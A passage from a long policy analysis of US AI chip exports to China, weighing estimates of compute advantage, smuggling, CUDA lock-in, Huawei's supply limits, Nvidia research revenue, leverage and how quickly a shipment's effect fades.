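Opponents of the sales most often cite an estimate from two reports by the same four researchers. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, October 2025) examined the B30A, a half-size Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China. The second report, published in December, applied the same method to the H200.

They convert every chip into equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. They estimate that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents in 2026. For China, they average two forecasts of Huawei's output, 62,000 and 160,000, and add 50 percent for other Chinese designers, which gives 167,000. They assume that buyers in the United States buy three quarters of the American chips that do not go to China. With no sales to China and no smuggling, the United States would get about 5.2 million, or 31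 times as many as China.

The other eight scenarios change how many American chips reach China and whether factories can make extra chips to fill the Chinese orders. These are the October results for the B30A:

| American chips that reach China in 2026 | US advantage if factories can make extra | US advantage if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 times | 31 times |
| 4 percent of planned output, all smuggled | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
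| 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 45 percent of all American companies' planned output | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

The 26 percent is the share of revenue that Nvidia earned in China before the 2022 controls. The 45 percent is for a scenario in which Chinese firms stockpile chips as they stockpiled chipmaking machines in 2024.

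Most of the fall comes at the top of the table. Smuggling 4 percent of American output cuts the advantage by almost two thirds, because that is 276,000 B300 equivalents and China makes only 167,000 of its own. There has never been a ban without smuggling, so the table's figure of 31 is a poor starting point. Epoch AI, a research group, counted allegations of diverted chips equal to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, a quarter of the computing power that China had legally imported or made. The H100 is the H200's predecessor and calculates at the same speed.

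The right-hand column may be closer to the truth for 2026, because makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold that year's entire output in advance. An H200 needs six stacks of this memory and Nvidia's Blackwell B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would otherwise go into 75,000 B200s. The Institute for Progress concludes that for each new H200 made for China, America loses 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. It found only weak public evidence of any such loss from selling the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia already had in stock in late 2025.

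### How number formats change the answer

Khan and colleagues used the same nine scenarios for the H200, with three changes. They assumed that China would spend as much as in the B30A case but get only 70 percent of the computing power, with at most $15 billion of state subsidy. They also assumed that China would still smuggle some Blackwells when H200 sales are legal. And they calculated every result twice, for two ways of storing numbers.

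A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes calculations less exact but can make them faster. An H200 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second with either 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. A B300 does 5,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion with 4-bit ones. So a B300 is about as fast as two and a half H200s for a developer who uses 8-bit numbers, and about as fast as seven and a half for one who can use 4-bit numbers for everything.

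In December 2025 it was unclear whether developers could train large models in 4 bits, and the researchers knew of no leading model trained in a way that used the B300's extra speed. They therefore give figures for both formats. With no sales and no smuggling, America's advantage in computing power produced in 2026 is 21 times in 8 bits and 49 times in 4 bits. The advantage is larger in 4 bits because they treat about 70 percent of American output as able to use the faster format, while Chinese chips gain nothing from it. If that 70 percent triples and the rest stays the same, the American total grows about 2.4 times. The earlier figure of 31 lies between the two because it used TPP, which counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one.

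With unrestricted H200 sales, America's advantage falls to single digits, but the report gives inconsistent ranges. Its summary gives 6.7 to 1.2. The main text gives 4.0 to 1.3 and 6.7 to 2.1, and says both assume 4-bit calculation. Since 4-bit calculation helps America, the higher range must be the 4-bit result and 4.0 to 1.3 the 8-bit result. The web page and the PDF contain the same error. The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 for the lowest figure doesn't affect the argument.

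All these ratios compare chips made in a single year, and the stock of chips already installed is much less lopsided. Oren Cass, chief economist at the think tank American Compass, says the United States has 74 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 14 percent, a ratio of about five. In October 2022 the shares were 51 and 33 percent. He credits the export controls for the change, though the American spending boom would have moved the shares in the same direction. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the Chinese stock at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, an estimate that could be off by a factor of ten. If it is right, a million H200s would add roughly a third to what Chinese firms already have. That is a large increase, but much smaller than a fall from 49 to 2 suggests.

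### Why the sales would add to Chinese supply

Opponents of the sales say that H200s sold in China cannot displace Huawei chips on any significant scale while China makes so few chips. If each H200 did mean one fewer Huawei chip, the buyer would gain little and the seller would have weakened a competitor.

Suppose Chinese companies want computing power equal to 2 million H200s this year, and Chinese factories can make the equivalent of 400,000. If Nvidia sells them a million, demand still exceeds the combined supply by 600,000, so Huawei sells everything it makes and China ends the year with 1.4 million instead of 400,000. Nvidia would begin to take customers from Huawei only after selling 1.6 million. This level of demand is realistic, since Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026.

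On this account, a lack of equipment for making processors and high-bandwidth memory limits Chinese output. Adamson and colleagues cite estimates that 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's processors work, compared with 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's. They expected China to make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for about 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, while other countries made 70 times as much memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China could make tens of millions of processors a year if it gave all its advanced production lines to Huawei, so memory looks like the tighter limit.

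Epoch AI expects that limit to last for some years. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, even though the gap in usable memory would narrow from 73-fold to 11-fold. By then, the lower speed of Huawei's chips would also limit its output.

Beijing also steers customers to Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure, so Huawei would have buyers whether or not Nvidia sold. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Hudson Institute fellow Feith (2026) argues that looser controls would "subsidize" China's effort to replace foreign chips, not prevent it.

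A supporter of the sales can answer that Huawei learns more from DeepSeek's engineers, who push its software to the limit, than from a government office that has to buy its chips. Khan and colleagues concede in a footnote that a complete ban might lead Beijing to send more Huawei chips to its best laboratories, but they think Beijing is already doing so. They cite DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei hardware even though it owned Nvidia chips. They add that better software would be of little use to a company that cannot make enough chips to run it on.

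The reply holds only while the equipment and memory controls remain effective. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) estimates that China will produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, but warns that output could be much higher if China solves its memory problem. In that case, American sales would start to displace Chinese chips much sooner than in the example above.

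### Three million H200s

McGuire argues that even a very successful Huawei would not matter much. He assumed that it would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. He also assumed that Nvidia, which made about 4.5 million in 2025, would increase its output by half each year. Huawei's computing power would still fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5 percent in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. According to Huawei's own plans, its 2026 chips would calculate more slowly than its best 2025 chip.

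He then supposed that Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia would produce that year. This would give China more computing power than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. A rough check supports him. The Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of an H200's TPP, so even 2 million of them would equal only 1.6 million H200s, and the imports would be nearly twice that. If four large Chinese companies shared the chips equally and each put its 750,000 in one place, each would have a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then in operation.

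The January 2026 rule capped sales well below 3 million chips. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, estimated the cap at about a million H200s, which would add two and a half times as much computing power as China's own production that year. The Institute for Progress also allowed for up to a million chips, but put that at four times Chinese output. CNAS put the total at 890,000, or about twice Chinese output. The three sources give similar numbers of American chips but different estimates of how much China makes.

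McGuire worried more about the precedent. If Washington applied the same formula to Blackwell chips a year later, China could buy 2.5 million of the best ones, more than ten times what its own factories would add in 2027.

He also expected the sales to help Chinese companies abroad. The rule kept H200s out of Chinese-owned data centres in other countries, but a company with enough Nvidia chips at home could send its Huawei chips overseas. Foreign customers would then bring in revenue and might come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

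### Where the case is weakest

The loop is hard to reconcile with the claim about supply. If Chinese factories cannot make more chips at any price, extra revenue lets one firm outbid another but does not increase the total number of Chinese chips. For China as a whole, users and revenue bring more computing power only while Nvidia is selling, or while Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres was meant to stop much of the renting.

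So the revenue loop is a better argument against selling every year than against selling once. After a single limited sale, the buyer's gain can last only through better methods, experienced engineers or AI that does research. Feith seems to accept something similar when he says that chips give China computing power today, while chipmaking machines let it make advanced chips tomorrow.

The estimates also measure computing power rather than capability. Chinese developers were producing strong models and winning users before any H200 arrived, as Phillips-Robins acknowledges. They can also get some of the benefit of American chips without owning any, through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Feith says that Chinese laboratories do this at scale. But DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have repeatedly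 named the shortage of chips as their main constraint. That is good evidence that more chips would help them, though not of how long the help would last.

CNAS concedes that the American lead will widen despite the sales if American computing power keeps tripling every year and sales to China stay fixed.

China's continued limits on Nvidia imports surprised forecasters most. Adamson and colleagues expected the limits to be short-lived or to shrink, since China could not meet its own demand for chips. McGuire called the refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered better chips, but Chinese customs officials told agents that the H200 was not permitted, and the government told companies to buy it only when necessary. Feith told the Senate that China had received no H200s by April 2026. He suggested that some officials wanted to force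 laboratories to use Huawei's chips and that others were holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, describes how Chinese commentators had argued openly over whether to buy the chips for speed or refuse them to help domestic suppliers.

Beijing's refusal does not disprove the claim that sales add to supply. If a government lets in only the chips its own industry cannot replace, those sales do add to supply. But the large estimates assume far more sales than have taken place. At the reported price of $27,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the October quarter amount to about 90,000 H200s, or 3 percent of McGuire's 3 million. Phillips-Robins expected that sales in the low hundreds of thousands would largely replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would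 take the total well past that level if Beijing let them in.

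## The case that selling keeps the buyer dependent

Supporters of the sales also expect a compounding gain, but for the seller. They argue that Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will keep wanting them, Huawei will lose the orders, and Nvidia will put the money into a better chip.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put this case bluntly on 15 July 2025, as Nvidia prepared to resume its H20 sales. He told CNBC that the aim was to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", as Rabello (2025) reported in *Lutnick*. A technology stack is the set of chips, software and AI models that developers use together. In the longer extract that Quartz printed, Lutnick said China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, so the United States should keep one step ahead of what it could make. By December the White House had put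 the gap between the chips approved Chinese buyers could get and the best chips at about 18 months, according to Albergotti (2025) in *The biggest fear in the AI race*.

In a radio interview on 16 December 2025 (Hewitt 2025, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that selling H200 chips to China takes revenue from Huawei and keeps several hundred thousand Chinese AI developers working with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Without those sales, he said, Huawei would grow large in a protected home market and then export cheap chips worldwide. In an interview on Dailymotion, he proposed judging who is winning the AI race by whose stack dominates the world market in about five years.

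The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, added that Chinese revenue pays for research into the next generation of chips. Its commentary, *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, supported the sales but objected to the government's 25 percent fee. Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau wrote the H200 rule, has applied similar reasoning to the rest of the world. He told a House committee in July 2026 that he would not replace the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule because that rule would have stymied the global AI ecosystem, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

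Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026 (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026), made the argument most often. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" that had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from nearly 95 percent to 50 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Trying to Best Serve Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls*, 2025). By October he was putting the share at zero, and said it was a mistake not to have China's researchers "build AI on American technology" (Fortune, 2025). That figure is hard to reconcile with a later count by the research firm IDC, which gave Nvidia 34 percent of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, though that count may include smuggled chips.

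These statements combine three separate mechanisms: software that is costly to abandon, orders that a competing chipmaker never gets, and revenue that pays for the seller's research. Any one of them could work even if the other two failed.

### What CUDA is, and what leaving it takes

CUDA is the software between a programmer's instructions and an Nvidia chip. Its lowest layer is a version of the programming language C++ for writing kernels, small programs that thousands of a chip's calculating units run at once on different pieces of data. Above that are libraries of kernels that Nvidia's engineers have written and tuned, including cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, and NCCL, which moves data between chips so that thousands of them can train one model. CUDA also includes tools for finding errors and slow spots.

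Most AI developers rarely touch any of this. They write in a framework such as PyTorch, which Meta developed, and when their program calls for a matrix multiplication, PyTorch picks a suitable Nvidia kernel.

A good kernel is hard to move to another chip because its author tuned it for one chip. For example, a kernel that multiplies large matrices splits them into blocks that just fill the chip's small, fast memory. On a chip with less fast memory, the same blocks don't fit, so the chip has to repeatedly fetch data from its slower main memory. The code may still give the right answer but run at a fraction of the speed.

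Suppose the Chinese firm with 10,000 H200s wants to move to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei has its own equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, and its own framework, MindSpore. The firm can keep most of its PyTorch code, since little of it is specific to the chip, as long as PyTorch works well with CANN. Its engineers must rewrite any kernels they wrote themselves. They must also replace the code that moves data between chips and retune it, because Huawei links its chips in different arrangements. ITIF describes a Huawei system that joins 384 Ascend 910Cs to compete with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwells.

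Engineers who move from CUDA to a younger platform also have to find out why results are wrong. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, that a developer who builds on CUDA can assume that a fault is probably in his own code and not in "the mountain of code underneath". On a younger platform it could be in either, so faults take longer to find.

Huang also said that Nvidia's engineers often make an AI laboratory's software run 1.5 to 3 times faster on the same chips. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but if it is roughly right, a firm that moved to an equally fast chip and lost the tuning would lose a third to two thirds of its computing capacity until it redid the work. For 10,000 chips at $27,000 each, the lost capacity would be worth $90 million to $180 million.

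The engineers' time costs about the same whether the firm has 100 chips or 10,000. If 60 engineers need a year and cost $20 million, that is 7 percent of the price of 10,000 H200s and more than seven times the price of 100. So CUDA ties small users to Nvidia more strongly than large ones. Patel raised this point with Huang. Five cloud companies supply about 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and companies of that size can write their own kernels. OpenAI has built Triton, a language for writing kernels, and Triton's software can also produce code for other makers' chips.

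Huang answered that most of the chips the cloud companies buy serve outside customers, who choose Nvidia because their software will then run almost anywhere. Nvidia has several hundred million processors in use. A start-up that writes its software for CUDA can rent from any cloud, and each one that does gives the clouds another reason to buy Nvidia chips. This is Arthur's increasing return to adoption, and it is the strongest part of the lock-in argument. But the companies that Washington cleared to buy H200s included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which resemble the five cloud companies much more than they resemble start-ups.

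The fixed cost may also be falling. Patel pointed out that writing kernels is a good task for AI systems because a kernel's speed is easy to measure. Huang said Nvidia already uses "a ton of AI" to write its own.

Patel then asked why chips should differ from cars and phones. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still came to dominate both markets. Huang replied that a driver can change brands in a day, while computing platforms are sticky, and gave the x86 and Arm processor families as examples. (Software written for one of these will not run directly on the other.)

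Huang was more worried about customers outside China. Chinese companies give many of their models away. If DeepSeek tuned its models for Huawei's chips first, Huang argued, developers in the Middle East or Africa who downloaded them would find that they ran best on Huawei hardware and buy it. Patel doubted that this would last, since anyone can adapt an open model to another chip, and American laboratories already run the same model on several kinds of chip. Huawei would also need chips to spare. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most of them within China. That shortage will not last forever, so Huang's warning is more serious for 2030 than it was for 2025.

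### The generator and the utility

Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares an AI chip to a generator. An electricity company can raise its price or cut off the supply at any time, but a generator's maker can't control what the owner powers with it, and the owner can later add a generator of another brand. On this view, a Chinese firm can write for CUDA now, put Chinese software on top of it later, and mix in Chinese chips as they improve. Huawei is also paying for technology that would let CUDA programs run on other chips.

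The article gives two American examples of developers that moved away from Nvidia chips. Google DeepMind made its early breakthroughs on Nvidia chips and now trains its Gemini models on processors that Google designed. Anthropic began on Nvidia chips and has since moved most of its work to Google's and Amazon's. Chinese laboratories can probably switch too, since their government is pressing them to and neither American company had that pressure.

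The analogy holds for control. If Washington stops all sales tomorrow, the H200s already in China will keep running. Nvidia, unlike the generator's maker, can withhold software updates, but old versions will still work. The two American examples are weaker evidence, because both companies had rich backers and a good chip to move to. Google spent years designing its own. Huang told Patel that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and that it uses other companies' chips because Google and Amazon invested billions in it early on, when Nvidia could not. He also said that without Anthropic there would be no growth in the use of Google's or Amazon's chips, but he left out Google's own use of its chips.

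A Chinese laboratory that stops buying from Nvidia has to use worse chips. Feith told the Senate that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

Feith's comparison overstates how dependent Chinese buyers are, though, because Washington doesn't let them buy Nvidia's best chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of the H200's computing speed, though it does worse on memory. The older the chip Washington allows, the less a customer gives up by leaving Nvidia. Selling only the "fourth best" chip, as Lutnick described the administration's policy, therefore gives buyers less reason to stay.

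Chinese firms can also leave Nvidia gradually. Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026) points out that a company can keep developing its models on Nvidia chips while using Chinese chips to answer some of its users' questions. DeepSeek has published software for running calculations and moving data on Huawei's Ascend 950. Other developers can build on it, so switching takes them less work. Training remains hard to move, as DeepSeek's failed attempt on Huawei hardware showed.

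If Washington wants to supply technology the way a utility supplies electricity, Just Security suggests renting out computing power or selling access to American models, because the provider can switch off either one. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres does the opposite by restricting the kind of access that can be switched off.

### Orders that Huawei does not get

Nvidia's sales can deprive Huawei of business even if the buyers have no loyalty to CUDA. A buyer of 10,000 H200s could instead have ordered about 12,500 Ascend 910Cs from Huawei for the same total computing speed. That order would have given Huawei revenue, practice making 12,500 more chips, and a demanding customer's complaints about its software.

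Huawei loses all three only if it has chips to spare. If it already sells everything it can produce, as Khan and colleagues argue, someone else buys those 12,500 Ascends, and Huawei loses little beyond the more demanding customer and perhaps a higher price.

American officials therefore hold two positions that are in tension. Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips is evidence that controls on chipmaking machines keep Huawei's output small, and the smaller that output is, the less Huawei loses when Nvidia takes an order. Sacks's argument becomes strong only once Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, and by then the machine controls will have failed. There is a case for getting Chinese developers used to Nvidia before that happens, but it again depends on lock-in rather than on Huawei losing revenue.

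Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, told Albergotti that Huawei's chips are "lousy" because of export controls, including the first Trump administration's ban on TSMC making advanced chips for Huawei. By his account, the controls created the demand that Nvidia now hopes to serve. Nvidia's spokesman rejected this and said that the controls had only fuelled foreign competitors.

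Beijing can also block the purchases. On 12 December 2025, four days after President Trump approved the H200, Sacks said that China had understood the strategy and was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Lutnick told senators the following April that Chinese cloud companies wanted to buy but the central government would not let them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. White House officials took Beijing's resistance as a sign that the imports would hurt Huawei. The resistance is fair evidence that Beijing believes this, but it also means that the strategy works only if the Chinese government allows the purchases despite knowing their purpose.

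Whether Huawei won or lost orders is a separate question, though IDC counted sharply higher Huawei shipments in early 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

### Revenue for the next chip

ITIF has also modelled what American chipmakers would lose if the United States stopped selling chips of every kind to China, from AI processors to car sensors (Long 2025, *Decoupling Risks*). American firms supplied about half of China's $151 billion chip market in 2024, so they would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year. Long assumes that they would keep spending 17.7 percent of their revenue on research, as they did in 2024, so research spending would fall by $14 billion, or 24 percent. If the firms lost only a quarter of their sales to China, both losses would be a quarter as large.

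The 24 percent is thus an assumption about how firms behave, not something Long observed. It would be right if research always moved in step with sales and if no American firm could sell its chips to anyone else. In the model, mainland Chinese firms also gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost sales, while South Korean firms gain $21 billion, because Long divides the sales by each country's present share of the world market. That division leaves out Beijing's steering of orders towards Huawei, the danger Sacks describes.

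According to a summary by CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that American firms affected by export controls lost $130 billion in stock market value, and that their bank lending, profitability and employment fell. The researchers covered controls in all industries since 1997, so their result is about exporters in general. A fall in share prices reflects what investors expect a firm to earn, and is weak evidence about its research.

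CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, compares research spending by the 30 companies in the main American index of chip shares before and after two events, the 2019 restrictions on Huawei and the October 2022 controls. Schumacher used transcripts of the companies' calls with investors to identify which ones said they had been affected, then compared spending in the two years before each event with the two years after. After 2019, the affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30 percent. After 2022, the affected companies raised it by 68 percent and the others by 27 percent. He found no case in which managers blamed the controls for a decline in innovation.

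Schumacher does not conclude that the controls helped. The companies affected in 2022 sold equipment for AI data centres, just as spending on those centres took off. Their research might have grown by 80 percent without the controls, and comparing two averages cannot show whether it would have. He also mentions government subsidies and the large profits that let leading firms absorb a loss. So the study is good evidence that research did not collapse, but only weak evidence against a modest loss. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, a 30 percent export tax cuts American research in computers and electronics by 1.1 percent. That fits Schumacher's figures and common sense better than Long's 24 percent, though a 30 percent tax is a milder measure than a ban.

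Nvidia's accounts suggest that the firm at the centre of the dispute is short of chips to sell and has plenty of money. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, about twice the figure of a year earlier, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. The H200 and its relatives brought in $2.4 billion from China. At the industry's usual rate, that would pay for about $420 million of research. In the same quarter Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders. Even the whole Chinese market, which Huang has put at $50 billion a year, would pay for less than $9 billion of research a year at that rate, about a third of one quarter's payout. (ITIF's complaint about the fee does hold up on this arithmetic. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, more than the research the sales would fund.)

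Investors and Nvidia disagree about what losing China will cost the company. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on foreign data centres could take $44 billion to $62 billion from Nvidia's data centre revenue in the following year. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the rule would have no effect on total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She is probably right as long as demand exceeds supply, because other customers will buy the chips that China does not get. Once supply catches up, losing a customer will mean losing sales. Long's argument may already apply to makers of memory and analogue chips, which account for $30 billion of the modelled loss and have not all shared in Nvidia's boom.

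### When dependence becomes leverage

Keeping Chinese customers benefits Nvidia, and it also gives the US government leverage if threatening to stop sales can change what the Chinese government does. The threat can work only if losing the chips would hurt China.

A firm that loses its supply of H200s has to use worse chips and pay to switch to them. The loss from using worse chips is as large as the benefit the H200s provided, so a seller can increase that kind of leverage only by helping the buyer more. Switching costs, by contrast, give the seller leverage without making the buyer more capable. Patel came close to this point when he asked Huang how Nvidia's chips could be much better than Huawei's if China would do just as well without them. Huang answered that people with no better choice take the one they have. That explains why Chinese firms would buy from Huawei, but not why selling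 them something better would do the United States no harm.

One proposal is meant to keep China dependent on American chips while giving it much less help. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) urged Lutnick to allow sales only of chips marginally better than the best that China can make in commercial quantities, and to hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's. The limit on chip quality would rise as Huawei improved. Because the chips would be only slightly better than China's own, nearly all the leverage would have to come from CUDA, and a large customer can leave CUDA for a fraction of what it spends on chips.

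Several findings would show that the leverage is real. One would be that Chinese firms free to buy either brand stay with Nvidia even when Huawei offers the same speed for less. Another would be that, after a cut-off, their new models are delayed by more than the missing chips can explain. The strongest evidence would be Beijing making a concession to restore the supply.

So far Beijing has leaned the other way. It is keeping out 600,000 H200s, worth about $16 billion, that are waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese companies may well depend on Nvidia, as Lutnick's remark about the cloud companies implies. But a threat to stop selling has to sway the government, which treats the purchases as a way to gain time. Jack Burnham makes that argument in FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), calling the sales a "reversible measure" that eases the strain on leading companies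 while China moves to its own chips.

Talking about leverage also weakens it. According to Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Financial Times, Chinese authorities told technology companies to halt their H20 orders after Lutnick's "addicted" remark, which Chinese leaders called insulting. The word is loaded in China because of the history of the opium trade. China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years, so the remark sped up an existing policy.

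A buyer can reach the same decision without feeling insulted. Suppose it costs a firm $20 million to prepare its software for Huawei's chips, and a sudden cut-off would cost it $100 million if it had not prepared. Preparing is worth the money if the firm puts the chance of a cut-off above 20 percent. American sales to China stopped in April 2025 and again in November 2026, so a sensible manager would put it at least that high. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Albergotti quotes, complained that the controls were pushing everyone in China to remove a "point of leverage that we can't even wield properly". He was arguing for selling, but buyers have the same reason to prepare when the seller may revoke the sale. Alibaba has ordered Nvidia's chips and also designs its own, which more than 650 outside customers were using through its cloud by August 2026.

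## The case that the effect fades unless AI becomes decisive soon

The predictions that chip sales strengthen China and that they keep it dependent both depend on chips sold in 2026 still making a difference in 2031. Other analysts doubt this and expect the boost from a limited sale to fade as the world makes more and better chips. On their view, the sale matters only if something decisive happens in AI before the boost is gone.

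### How fast a shipment shrinks

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a shipment equal to 10 percent of this year's output would equal 4 percent of next year's, 1.6 percent of the year after's and about 0.3 percent of output four years from now. Even if no chip fails, the shipment's size relative to annual output falls each year to 0.4 of what it was the year before, which is a persistence factor of 0.4.

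The H200 sales of 2026 look small on this scale. Nvidia's licensed sales came to about 90,000 chips in the October quarter, and 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. If all 690,000 had been running in China in January 2026, they would have made up at most 4.6 percent of the world's stock of AI chips, which had by then passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock's computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, the chips' share would fall to 1.8 percent after one year and 0.7 percent after two.

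The world's stock is the right comparison for judging a shipment's effect on a race against American companies, but how much it helps the buyer depends on the buyer's own stock. About 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A tenth of 15 million is 1.5 million, so the same 690,000 chips would have added nearly half to what China had. (On ChinaTalk's estimate of the Chinese stock, 2.8 million, they would have added a quarter.) A shipment matters for longer when the buyer can get less elsewhere. If China's own total then grew by only 50 percent a year, because its factories lacked memory and machines, the shipment would still be adding about a fifth two years later.

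Nobody knows how long the 2.5-fold growth will last. Growth was about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips sell in volume.

### How long an H200 stays useful

Chips also age, which is a separate effect from dilution. By Epoch AI's count, Ampere, Nvidia's 2020 generation, supplied 62 percent of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2023 and 21 percent a year later. The computing power of the Ampere chips themselves fell by only 7 percent over that year, so nearly all of the drop in their share came from the addition of newer chips.

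Older generations of Nvidia chips have tended to fall below half of the company's total computing power about four years after their introduction. Hopper, the 2022 generation that includes the H200, has followed this pattern. By mid-2026, the newer Blackwell chips alone made up half of the combined computing power of all makers' AI chips.

Owners scrap working chips sooner when the replacements are much better. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled about every 1.43 years. Release prices doubled only about every five years, and power use every fifteen. At those rates, a new chip is roughly eleven times as fast as one released five years earlier, for twice the price and a quarter more electricity. An American company with a full data centre and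 no spare power can then do about nine times as much work by replacing its five-year-old chips.

If such a company replaces its chips once new ones do four times as much work per watt, it would replace them about every 3.2 years at Nvidia's past pace of improvement, or every 2.1 years if that pace were 50% faster. Faster releases would therefore shorten the working life of an H200 in America, which would otherwise have been used to train leading models until about 2028 under the four-year pattern.

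Chinese firms cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips, which are much more efficient than the H200. They would have to replace an H200 with a Huawei chip, and Huawei's chips are improving more slowly than Nvidia's, so they have reason to keep the H200 running for longer. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) says that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before export controls tightened in 2023. Export controls on new chips therefore lengthen the useful life of the old ones already in the country.

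The H200 seems to be falling behind faster at inference than its calculating speed suggests. Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent and must keep a very long text in memory. One GB300, Nvidia's best Blackwell system, scores eight times as high as an H200, and Rubin scores 2.2 times as high as the GB300, according to a Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On those figures, 10,000 H200s can do the work of 1,250 GB300s or about 570 Rubin chips. The index measures what the hardware could do in principle, and when Epoch AI ran a real model, the GB300 reached only about half its predicted output, so the true gap may be smaller. The gap is also smaller when price is counted, since the GB300 gives only 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar as the older chips, by Epoch AI's figures for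 late 2025.

For training, the computing power of the buyer's cluster relative to the world's largest matters most. The largest cluster's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In McGuire's example of 3 million H200s, each of four Chinese companies could build a site almost three times as powerful as any then in operation. At this pace, such a site would remain the most powerful for about eleven months. A cluster of 10,000 H200s had an eighth of the largest cluster's computing power in August 2024 and a thirtieth by June 2025.

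### When imports cost the buyer more than they bring

The calculation so far has left out any growth in the buyer's own chip industry. Suppose instead that the industry makes 1 unit of computing power this year and doubles its output every year. The buyer can also import 4 units in each of the first two years, but if it does, its own industry loses customers and falls a year behind. The table shows the total units the buyer has obtained by the end of each year.

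| Year | Home output without imports | Total without imports | Home output with imports and a one-year delay | Total with imports and a one-year delay | Total with imports and no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 12 | 15 |
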